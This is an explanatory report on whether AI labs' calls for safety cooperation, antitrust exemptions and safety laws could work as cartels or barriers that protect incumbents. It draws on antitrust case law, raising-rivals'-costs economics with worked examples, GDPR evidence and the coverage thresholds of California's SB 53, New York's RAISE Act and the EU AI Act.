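# AI safety cooperation as a cover for cartels and incumbent protection

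## What is the worry about AI firms cooperating on safety?

On 15 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask Washington for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The week before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

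Antitrust law, or competition law, exists to stop firms from agreeing not to compete. Several leading AI developers say that some dangers of their technology are too large for one company to handle alone and require joint standards, shared limits or new law. The worry is that these arrangements could work as a cartel, an agreement among competitors to limit competition, for example over price, output, quality or the pace of innovation. A related worry is that safety law could become a regulatory moat, a legal barrier to entry that protects the firms already in the market.

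### Why the labs say they need to cooperate

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training is the expensive process of adjusting the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how a model behaves. Frontier labs mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. This gives customers an alternative to buying access from a frontier lab, and gives small firms something to build on. But the developer cannot take back downloaded copies, which is why open-weight models come up so often in arguments about safety.

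The labs' case for cooperation begins with the competition among them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives spur on a "race to the bottom." Suppose two labs each have a new model that needs three more months of testing. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other and both models are safer. If only one waits, it loses customers to its rival, and the public still faces an undertested model. Each lab does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the labs and quoted Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

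Much of the evidence that this pressure changes behaviour is testimony. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes two safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led work there on keeping AI systems to their designers' intentions, said in May 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The other said that even if a lab wants to act responsibly, its rivals "can still cut corners to catch up". Further evidence comes from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the labs' doubt that others would follow. That may be right, but some labs also disagreed with the letter. Amodei, for example, still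 thinks a pause "made little sense back then".

Sellers in any market could use the prisoner's dilemma argument to justify fixing prices. Two bakers would both earn more if both doubled their prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, so bread stays cheap. Competition law deliberately keeps the bakers in this dilemma because their customers benefit from it. Whether AI labs should be allowed to escape theirs depends on whom the race harms. An agreement to slow down helps the public if the race exposes them to dangerous models and hurts them if the race mostly produces better and cheaper ones, and a single agreement could easily do both.

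Some forms of cooperation raise the problem more than others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, reports of incidents and near misses, exchange of research methods, pooled computing power, jointly built test models, common technical standards and agreed pauses in development. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and neither gave up any freedom to compete. The purpose of a pause, however, is for firms to give up that freedom temporarily.

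### What competition law forbids

American antitrust law starts from the *Sherman Act* of 1890. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints, as the FTC explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. Read literally, Section 1 would cover even two people who form a business partnership. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $100 million, or more where the gains or losses were larger, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Private parties who sue and win can collect triple damages.

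Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal "per se", which means that proof of the agreement settles the case and no justification counts. Price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets are the standard examples, and an FTC speech on trade associations adds certain kinds of boycott. Agreements to restrict output are normally illegal per se too. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". According to the FTC's summary, they consider what kind of agreement it is, what harm could follow, and whether the firms reasonably need it to achieve some benefit to competition. Many dealings between rivals pass, and the FTC says that joint ventures, trade associations and standard-setting bodies are often good for competition.

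Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it. Tacit collusion, in which rivals hold back without an explicit agreement because each expects the others to respond, generally does not violate it either. Felstead's 2025 paper cites the Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision on this point.

Even the rule of reason may not protect a lab that defends its cooperation on safety grounds, because courts applying the rule weigh only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to a monitored pause in AI development,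 since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company lawyer could not count on that, and the uncertainty may deter some cooperation that a court would have allowed. Antitrust specialists still mostly oppose a special exemption for AI. The most common answer from a panel of specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was no exemption but some guidance from the agencies, and one panellist recalled a long history of industry groups "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

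The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition. *AI & Antitrust*, by Hua and Belfield, describes a similar tension between EU law and proposals for AI developers to cooperate.

### Three routes to harm

Cooperation on safety could damage competition by three routes, and they call for different evidence and different remedies.

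(a) *Rivals agree to hold back.* Labs might promise one another to delay releases, cap the size of training runs or keep certain capabilities off the market. Since no participant falls behind another, each has less reason to improve its product or cut its price. This is an ordinary cartel, which section 1 directly targets.

(b) *A group shuts out non-members.* If the largest labs ran a body that certified models as safe, and big customers began to insist on the certificate, a developer outside the body would lose those customers however good its model was. Economists call this foreclosure, which means denying rivals the inputs, customers or legal permission they need to compete. The FTC gives the example of local real estate brokers who pooled their listings in a shared database. This helped buyers, but some broker associations kept certain competitors out or put low-fee brokers at a disadvantage.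 The agency sees a problem only where the members have a significant share of the market and outsiders find it hard to compete without what the group provides.

(c) *Firms persuade government to exclude rivals for them.* Government can do this through a licence, a testing requirement or a ban. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to "lock in its own dominance". This problem is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, over the public. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to makers of patented drugs designing an approval process for generics that is so costly that none reaches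 the market.

When firms request an antitrust exemption, they ask government for permission to make an agreement that the law might otherwise forbid. Felstead points out that if a statute instead required labs to stop development when a model crossed a set capability threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A customer might wait just as long for a better model under the statute as under a private pact, but elected legislators would have made the decision, and American courts give that difference great weight.

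### Why firms may lobby against their rivals

In the leading case, 41 Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued 24 eastern railroads in the 1950s. The railroads had hired a public relations firm to campaign for lower weight limits, higher taxes on heavy trucks and stricter enforcement. They argued partly on safety grounds, saying that heavy trucks wrecked the roads, broke speed and weight laws and endangered other drivers. Much of the campaign material appeared under the names of independent citizens' groups, although the firm had produced it and the railroads had paid for it. The governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose in approaching lawmakers was to destroy the truckers as competitors.

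The railroads won anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc* (1961), held that the Sherman Act does not reach joint efforts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws. The Act covers restraints that private parties create, and here any restraint would come from valid government action. Representatives also need to hear what people want, including people with money at stake, and a contrary reading would have collided with the constitutional right to petition the government. So the railroads' motive made no legal difference. The Court thought it "neither unusual nor illegal" to seek a law in the hope of hurting a competitor. It called the deception reprehensible and then treated it as irrelevant to the Sherman Act. (The truckers, it noted, had used the same trick.)

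Four years later, in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that joint efforts to influence officials are lawful even if the firms intend to eliminate competition. Lawyers call the combined rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In its 1961 opinion, the Court left room to punish a "mere sham", a campaign that pretends to seek government action but actually interferes directly with a rival's business. In 1972, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Court added that the right of petition does not necessarily protect companies that act together to keep others from "free and unlimited access" to courts and agencies. The doctrine also does not cover a private pact that firms carry out while they wait for Congress to approve it.

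An AI lab that sincerely tries to persuade Congress to ban its competitors' products is therefore mostly safe from antitrust suits, whatever its reasons. Harm by route (c) is much more a political problem than an antitrust one, because the remedy for a bad law is to defeat or repeal it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation of why legislators give industries what they want in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). A favourable rule can be worth a great deal to each of a few firms, which gives them reason to organise, while its cost is spread so thinly over millions of customers that they hardly notice it and don't organise against it. Stigler expected industries to seek regulation as well as endure it, and above all to seek control over who may enter the market. In one test, he found that states in the early 1930s set looser truck weight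 limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads had less to fear from trucking.

In a 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists", another economist, Bruce Yandle, added the point that matters most for AI. Some American states and towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists publicly supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because the bans closed their lawful competitors that day. The two groups never had to meet, but the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers had the money to support those politicians.

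The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours market solutions, applies the story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the big developers as the bootleggers. It says such alliances "need not be cynical", because people in an industry may share the advocates' fears. It also sees a motive in the competitive market, where five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. Firms under that kind of pressure have good reason to want protection from competition. This does not show that they have acted on it, and the same figures suggest that no firm had yet gained much of a lasting advantage over its rivals.

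Yandle's story explains why a law gains support, but not whether the law is good. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales might both reduce drunkenness and enrich bootleggers. The story also fits AI imperfectly, because a lab like Anthropic makes a moral case for safety and also sells AI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether moral concern or commercial interest is behind a given proposal.

### Insincere, self-serving or harmful?

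Critics of the labs often conflate three claims: that the labs are insincere, that the rules they want would benefit them, and that those rules would be bad for the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, accuse the labs of insincerity when they call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* interpreted Ferguson as making the same accusation, although the words Godoy quotes from him are about barriers to entry, and so about benefit. The Washington Examiner alleges capture "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for argument's sake that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race whose speed it proposes to help set, and that an industry should not police itself.

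Each claim can be true without the others. The trial judge found that the Pennsylvania railroads wanted to ruin the truckers, but overweight trucks may still have damaged the roads. A lab whose staff sincerely fear catastrophe could draft a testing rule that no small developer can afford and that makes nobody safer. One can judge a lab's sincerity by comparing its public statements with its actions and lobbying. Whether it benefits from a rule depends on how the rule affects costs, market shares and entry by new firms. Whether the public benefits depends on how much danger the rule removes and how much people lose through higher prices, less choice and less innovation.

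A firm that stands to gain from a rule has a reason to exaggerate the danger the rule addresses. Legislators should therefore discount the firm's claims about that danger and look for evidence from people who don't stand to gain. This is hard in AI because the labs know far more about their own models than any regulator does.

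## How can a rule that costs everyone money help the largest firms?

Suppose a new law makes every AI developer pay for outside safety tests. The largest developers may want the law even though they must pay too, because it may hurt their rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage by making competitors' production more expensive or harder, not by improving one's own. The theory sets stricter conditions than most popular versions of it, because a high compliance cost does not by itself protect anyone.

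### Why a mine owner might want higher wages

An early example is the coal dispute behind the Supreme Court's lobbying ruling in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*. The trustees of the union's welfare fund sued the partners in a coal company for royalties due under a 1950 wage agreement, and the partners responded with an antitrust claim. They alleged that the union and the large mine operators had agreed to end overproduction by eliminating the smaller companies, in part by imposing the terms of the 1950 agreement on every mine "regardless of ability to pay". A jury found against the union. The Supreme Court sent the case back because of its ruling on lobbying, but it also held that a union loses its antitrust exemption when it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage scale on others.

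In a 1968 article on the case, "Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry", the economist Oliver Williamson offered an explanation for why an employer would conspire to pay higher wages. Large mines used more machinery and less labour per ton than small mines, so the same wage increase added less to their cost per ton. If a large mine needs one hour of work per ton and a small mine needs two, a wage increase of $1 an hour adds $1 to the large mine's cost per ton and $2 to the small mine's. If the price of coal then rises by $1.50 because the small mines cut back, the large mine makes 50 cents more on every ton.

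Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, found two weaknesses in this account. Williamson assumed that small unionised mines would not drop the union, and his conclusion seemed to require the surviving mines to collude on price, which is hard in an industry with so many firms. Henderson thought the royalty might resolve the second weakness. Every unionised mine paid the union's fund a fixed sum per ton, which discouraged it from producing more, much as a price agreement would have.

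### The price has to rise by more than the cost

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, stated the general theory. They imagine one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors, each too small to affect the market price. The dominant firm serves the demand that remains after the fringe has sold all it wants to sell. When something raises the fringe's costs, the fringe sells less at any given price, and the dominant firm can then charge more for the quantity it was already selling. It gains if

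Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the price it can charge at its old output and ΔAC is the rise in its own average cost at that output. If the condition holds, the firm earns more without changing anything, and it can usually do better still by adjusting how much it sells.

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the theory to government rules. One can write their result for the price rise as

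Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

Here ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. When the price rises by a dollar, the rivals supply s more units and customers buy d fewer. If a rule adds $10 to the rivals' marginal cost, and s is 3 and d is 1, the dominant firm can charge $7.50 more. It gains from the rule as long as its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers are more willing to stop buying, so that d is 9, the price rises by only $2.50. Since the fraction is never greater than one, a dominant firm can't gain unless the rule raises its rivals' marginal cost by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

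The 1984 paper also answers part of Henderson's objection to Williamson. Large producers can gain without colluding, because higher costs at the small producers are enough to raise the market price.

Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to ruin its rivals and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if no rival leaves the market. They also noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

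In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) turned the idea into a two-step test for antitrust courts. A court would first ask whether a firm's conduct unavoidably and significantly raised its competitors' costs, and then whether this gave the firm the power to raise its price. The article is about contracts between firms and their suppliers, not laws. For example, a shop might get manufacturers to agree not to sell to the shop next door. Even for such contracts, they expected few claims of exclusion to pass both steps.

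Their treatment of fixed costs matters for AI because many proposed safety duties are largely fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells. A developer that tests a model before release, or writes a safety plan, spends about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. A fixed cost lowers an established rival's profit but doesn't make the next unit more expensive to produce, so the rival has no reason to sell less and the market price doesn't change. A duty of this kind can help incumbents only if its cost is large enough to close a rival down or stop a new firm from starting.

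### A worked example with five firms

Suppose every firm in a market has the same cost per unit. The first unit sells for 60 more than it costs to make, and each further unit sold by any firm lowers the price by 1. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. If there are n firms, each does best by selling 60/(n+1) units. The price is then 60/(n+1) above unit cost, so each firm earns a profit of (60/(n+1))².

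With five firms, each sells 10 units at a margin of 10 and earns 100. With four, each sells 12 units at a margin of 12 and earns 144. If a safety rule imposes a fixed cost of 110 on every firm, five firms earning 100 each can't all pay it, so one leaves. The other four then each earn 144 before the new cost and 34 after it, so they are much worse off than before despite having one fewer competitor.

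Suppose instead that the four already do everything the rule requires, so only the fifth firm faces the bill of 110. It leaves, and each of the others gains 44.

| | Firms left | Margin | Earnings of each remaining firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Every firm pays 110 | 4 | 12 | 34 |
| Only the fifth firm pays 110 | 4 | 12 | 144 |

The four firms gain from the rule even if it costs them money, as long as it costs each of them less than 44 and the fifth firm more than 100.

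If identical firms all pay a new fixed cost that removes one of them, the survivors benefit only when two firms become one. To remove one firm out of n, the cost must exceed what each firm earns now. The survivors therefore gain only if their earnings before the new cost more than double, which requires (n+1)/n to be greater than the square root of 2, or about 1.41. That ratio is 1.5 for two firms but only about 1.33 for three, and it keeps falling as n grows. For example, if two firms earn 400 each, a cost of 450 would leave one monopolist earning 900 before the cost and 450 after it.

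A much larger cost could remove several firms. In the five-firm market, a cost of 230 would leave only two firms, each earning 170. But identical firms can't know in advance which of them will survive. A firm with two chances in five of earning 170 would earn 68 on average, less than the 100 it already earns. A firm that is confident of surviving would expect to gain, but it probably has some advantage that the others lack.

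Salop and colleagues show an exception in which a whole industry of small competitors can gain from a rule that raises everyone's costs, if the rule adds more to the cost of the last, most expensive units than to the average cost. The price follows the cost of those last units, so the rule has the same effect as an agreement to produce less. A dominant firm doesn't need such a rule, because it can already restrict its own output. Most testing and reporting duties don't fit this exception, though a legal limit on output might.

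Outside that case, a critic making the moat argument has to show that the cost falls unevenly, and that enough rivals would leave, stay out or charge more for the incumbents to recover their own share of it. Showing that an AI law would cost each developer $10 million is not enough. The number of firms also matters. If forty firms compete in the model above and one leaves, each survivor's earnings rise only from about 2.14 to 2.25.

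Salop and colleagues suggest using the theory as a filter. If a rule could not plausibly profit firms by raising their rivals' costs, one can reject the explanation that they wanted it to limit competition. Otherwise the question stays open, because a rule may both raise incumbents' profits and benefit consumers.

### Asymmetry in coal safety law

Henderson studied a law that resembles the second case in the example. In 1966 Congress extended the federal safety rules for large coal mines to small ones. The union and the large operators lobbied for the change, and small non-union operators lobbied against it. Henderson gives three reasons why such laws burden small mines more. Large mines can comply more cheaply per ton, and they may already meet the standard. Their better-paid workers also value safety more and will give up more in wages to get it, which offsets some of the cost.

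Henderson estimated that about 2,500 small mines closed in response. The union and some large companies had already tried other ways to fight non-union coal, including a minimum wage for government suppliers and a boycott. Henderson thought safety was a shrewd next choice, since "being against safety is like being against motherhood."

However, small mines were more dangerous. In the early 1960s, mines with fewer than ten workers had more than twice as many deaths per hour worked as those with 250 or more. Henderson doubted that the law was worth its cost, but still credited it with preventing about 20 deaths and 400 other injuries a year in the smallest mines, although only the fall in non-fatal injuries was statistically significant. Coal share prices didn't fit the moat theory either. While Congress considered the 1966 law, the shares of four listed coal companies did worse than expected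 given the movement of the whole market, which Henderson called an enigma. The companies' shares did better than expected around the time of another safety law in 1969, but there were too few companies to settle much.

### Where an AI rule could fall unevenly

Frontier labs already employ people to test their models for dangerous abilities. A law that requires such tests may add little to their costs, while a newcomer has to hire a team or pay an outside tester. This is the closest parallel to the 1966 coal law, but it holds only if the law requires what the labs already do and would have kept doing. A lab that planned to cut its safety team loses money if the law makes it keep the team. Comparing the text of a rule with each lab's existing practice would help show how much new work the rule requires.

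Larger firms can also spread the fixed cost of a rule over more users. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, pointed out that the most capable AI models cost a great deal to train and very little to run for one more user. The developer with the most users therefore has the lowest average cost, and a fixed cost added by law works the same way. A $20 million testing bill is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. A flat duty is much more likely to close the second company than the first. Whether real duties are flat is an empirical question, and lawmakers can exempt developers below a set level of computing power, revenue or spending.

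Some rules would be cheap to follow for a developer that keeps its model on its own servers and impossible for one that publishes the weights. A lab that sells access can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw a model, and it may already do all of this for commercial reasons. An open-weight developer can't monitor copies that run on other people's machines, so it couldn't comply with a law that requires monitoring, however much it spent. The size of this disadvantage depends largely on whether the rule requires a particular method, such as monitoring, or a result that developers could reach in different ways.

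The fourth source is influence over the drafting. The R Street Institute warns that large firms know more about the technology than lawmakers do, and can use that knowledge to define the legal categories of developer so that others bear the costs. Those firms have also already paid to organise themselves politically, whereas entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market have no lobbyists. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) similarly predicts that the biggest companies will shape technology laws in general, even those meant to restrain them. Both are general predictions and don't show that any particular clause came from a lab. Better evidence would be successive drafts of a bill, with the comments that led to each change.

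Salop and colleagues give another reason to watch for rules aimed at firms that do not exist yet. An established rival has already sunk money into its business and will fight hard to protect its earnings. A potential entrant has less to lose and will spend less to defeat the rule, but its output would have lowered the price just as much as the rival's. Blocking entrants is therefore a "better buy" for an incumbent that has to win a political contest.

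### What could spoil the advantage

Rivals can find ways to reduce what such a rule costs them. After the union and two large coal companies asked the government to set a minimum wage for its suppliers in the 1950s, many non-union operators split their businesses in two on paper. The mine went on paying less and sold only to the screening plant, which paid the minimum wage to its few workers and sold the coal to the government. AI developers might share the cost of testing, hire a specialist firm, or build on a model someone else has tested. They might also move to a country with laxer rules, although this does not help if the law covers every model sold to local customers. How far these responses would go depends on what an outside test costs, whether the regulator accepts shared results, and whether the rule applies again when a small firm modifies an approved model.

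Rivals can also fight the rule before it passes, but the incumbents may have more to gain than the rivals have to lose. In the five-firm example, the four protected firms together gain 176 and the fifth loses 100, so the four win if both sides spend up to what is at stake. Krattenmaker and Salop make the same point about firms that bid against each other for a supplier. They add that rivals who stay in business may not resist very hard, because they too can charge more once the price rises. The article calls these rivals "conscripted cartelists". But each of the four protected firms would gain 44 whether it lobbied or not, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others. The excluded firm may also be rich. Vipra and Korinek listed Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, among the leading suppliers of open models in 2023. Lobbying records can show which firms on each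 side spent money.

Another objection is that the rules bind incumbents too. The frontier labs train the most powerful models, so a rule about powerful models applies to them first. Legislators may also add duties that no lab requested. In coal, for example, the large operators supported parts of the 1969 safety law that brought more small mines under strict rules, but they opposed some of its requirements on dust, roof supports and ventilation. Henderson found that the law made coal significantly more expensive to mine. The objection defeats the moat argument if a rule costs the labs more than they gain from weaker competition. Testing this would require each lab's added costs, including revenue lost to late releases, and an estimate of how many competitors the rule would remove. A lab that supports a rule may also have misjudged that balance, or may accept a loss because it believes the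 danger is real.

Liability mostly weakens large firms' protection from competition. If developers must pay for harm that their models cause, those with the most users will pay most of the total. A small company can go bankrupt before it has paid a large judgment, so the threat of one may also deter it less. Dickinson would rely on general law, such as compensation for harm and the law of fraud, rather than special AI statutes. But insurance could reverse the pattern. If customers insist that every developer be insured, and insurers charge more to firms with no record, newcomers would pay more for each dollar of sales. Whether liability favors large firms therefore depends on the premiums that large and small developers pay, any cap on damages, and whether developers are liable for what strangers do with models they have modified.

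Finally, customers may resist, because they pay the higher price. In the example they buy 48 units instead of 50 and pay 2 more for each, which leaves them worse off by 98. Together with the fifth firm they lose 198, more than the four firms gain, so a united opposition could outspend the rule's supporters. Krattenmaker and Salop, like Stigler, doubt that customers will unite. Even large business customers may not fund a campaign if they compete with one another, because their rivals would get the same cheap supplies without paying for it. Customers are more likely to resist by switching suppliers. When they can easily move to a supplier that the rule does not cover, d in the formula is large and the incumbents can raise their prices very little. One could test this by measuring how many customers change models after a price rise, and how much of their spending goes to suppliers that the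 rule does not cover.

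## Do compliance costs keep small developers out in practice?

No frontier AI law has been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effect on competition. The closest well-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the European Union passed in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as having it erased, and requires firms to protect the data and often to ask for consent before using it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. The law makes little allowance for a firm's size, so a two-person app developer has most of the same duties as Google.

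### Apps after the EU's privacy law

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. The apps that left around that time had accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage.

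The fall in new apps probably mattered more. The paper estimates that entry dropped by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40 percent, which suggests that developers could not reliably tell in advance which apps would fail, and that many of the missing ones would have succeeded. Using a model of consumer demand, the paper estimates that the lower entry rate would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32 percent. That figure excludes any gains from better privacy.

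The study has no control group, because the GDPR applies to any developer with users in the EU. In the year after enforcement began, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU. The authors think developers everywhere were reacting to the GDPR. Some other worldwide cause could have produced the same pattern, and in 2017 Google was removing apps that broke its rules. However, the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, and apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter. These findings are convincing evidence that the GDPR caused much of the change, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

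Compliance costs were only part of the problem, because the GDPR also restricts the use of personal data for advertising. In a survey of 650 German developers, 38 percent of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue, and one in seven of all the developers had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. A law that makes an AI developer publish a safety report doesn't restrict how it earns money, so the app figures probably overstate the effect of such a law.

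### Why websites kept Google

A count of apps doesn't show whether large firms gained market share. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied that question in *Privacy & market concentration*, looking at companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

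One week after enforcement began, the average site used 15 percent fewer suppliers. Market concentration also rose, as measured by an index that adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms, and it rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171. When a site had used Google's advertising platform alongside a competitor and dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen by 6.2 percent, so the law helped those two companies rather than larger suppliers in general.

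Customers dropped the small suppliers here, perhaps because a large supplier had a better product or seemed less of a legal risk. Paperwork did not bankrupt those suppliers. A size threshold that exempts small developers would not prevent them from losing customers this way. For example, a bank might choose a frontier lab with a published safety plan over a startup that the law doesn't require to have one.

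The effect had mostly faded by the end of 2018. The number of suppliers per site and the overall concentration index were back to about their earlier levels, although advertising remained 6.3 percent more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have relaxed once they noticed the lack of fines. The study therefore can't show what sustained enforcement would have done. It also counts relationships between websites and suppliers rather than money.

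Other studies mostly reach similar conclusions. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that the GDPR cut the profits of exposed firms by 8 percent on average and those of small technology companies by almost twice as much, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the law modestly improved data protection but reduced startup activity and raised concentration.

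There is also contrary evidence. Wu and Pang (2021), in *How Data Privacy Regulations Affect Competition*, found that competition became more volatile among free apps, which they interpret as good for competition, and less volatile among paid ones. *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market*, which uses 26 months of data from the top charts of Apple's store, found that foreign apps gained ground on local ones in EU countries, with no confirmed change in the average size of publishers. The paper's proposed explanation is that the law reassured people about unfamiliar sellers, since the gains were larger among free apps and in countries where people worry more about privacy. The study could have missed the loss of many small apps, because its data exclude those that never reached the charts. But its results suggest that a credible safety rule could help a little-known AI developer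 win customers who would otherwise stay with a well-known one.

### Which developers the AI laws cover

Unlike the GDPR, the main AI laws put their heaviest duties on very few firms. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts further duties on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue of parent companies and other affiliates counts, so a large technology company can't avoid these further duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

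New York has adopted nearly the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the Act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier State Senate text defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. That definition would have covered a well-funded startup with no sales, which the $500 million revenue test exempts. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

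The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its higher tier at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure (DLA Piper, 2025), and has no revenue test for that tier.

| | Computing line | Revenue line for the heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | $500 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
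| EU AI Act, higher tier | 10^25 operations | None | In force |

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the model is below the higher tier. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts a provider from most of the documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary, and it loses the exemption if the model falls into the higher tier.

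### Would these laws crush a startup?

If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. This is only a rough estimate, but it is consistent with Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* puts the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

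A startup with 20 employees and $5 million in revenue might train a model with 10^24 operations for about $1.4 million. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would apply to it, so the claim that these American laws would crush such a company is wrong. In the EU, it would probably have to meet the basic duties for general-purpose models, or a shorter list if it publishes the model's weights.

A rarer kind of startup has trained a $140 million model but earns only $50 million a year. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires it to publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. The startup must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic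 risk. A few employees could probably do this alongside other work.

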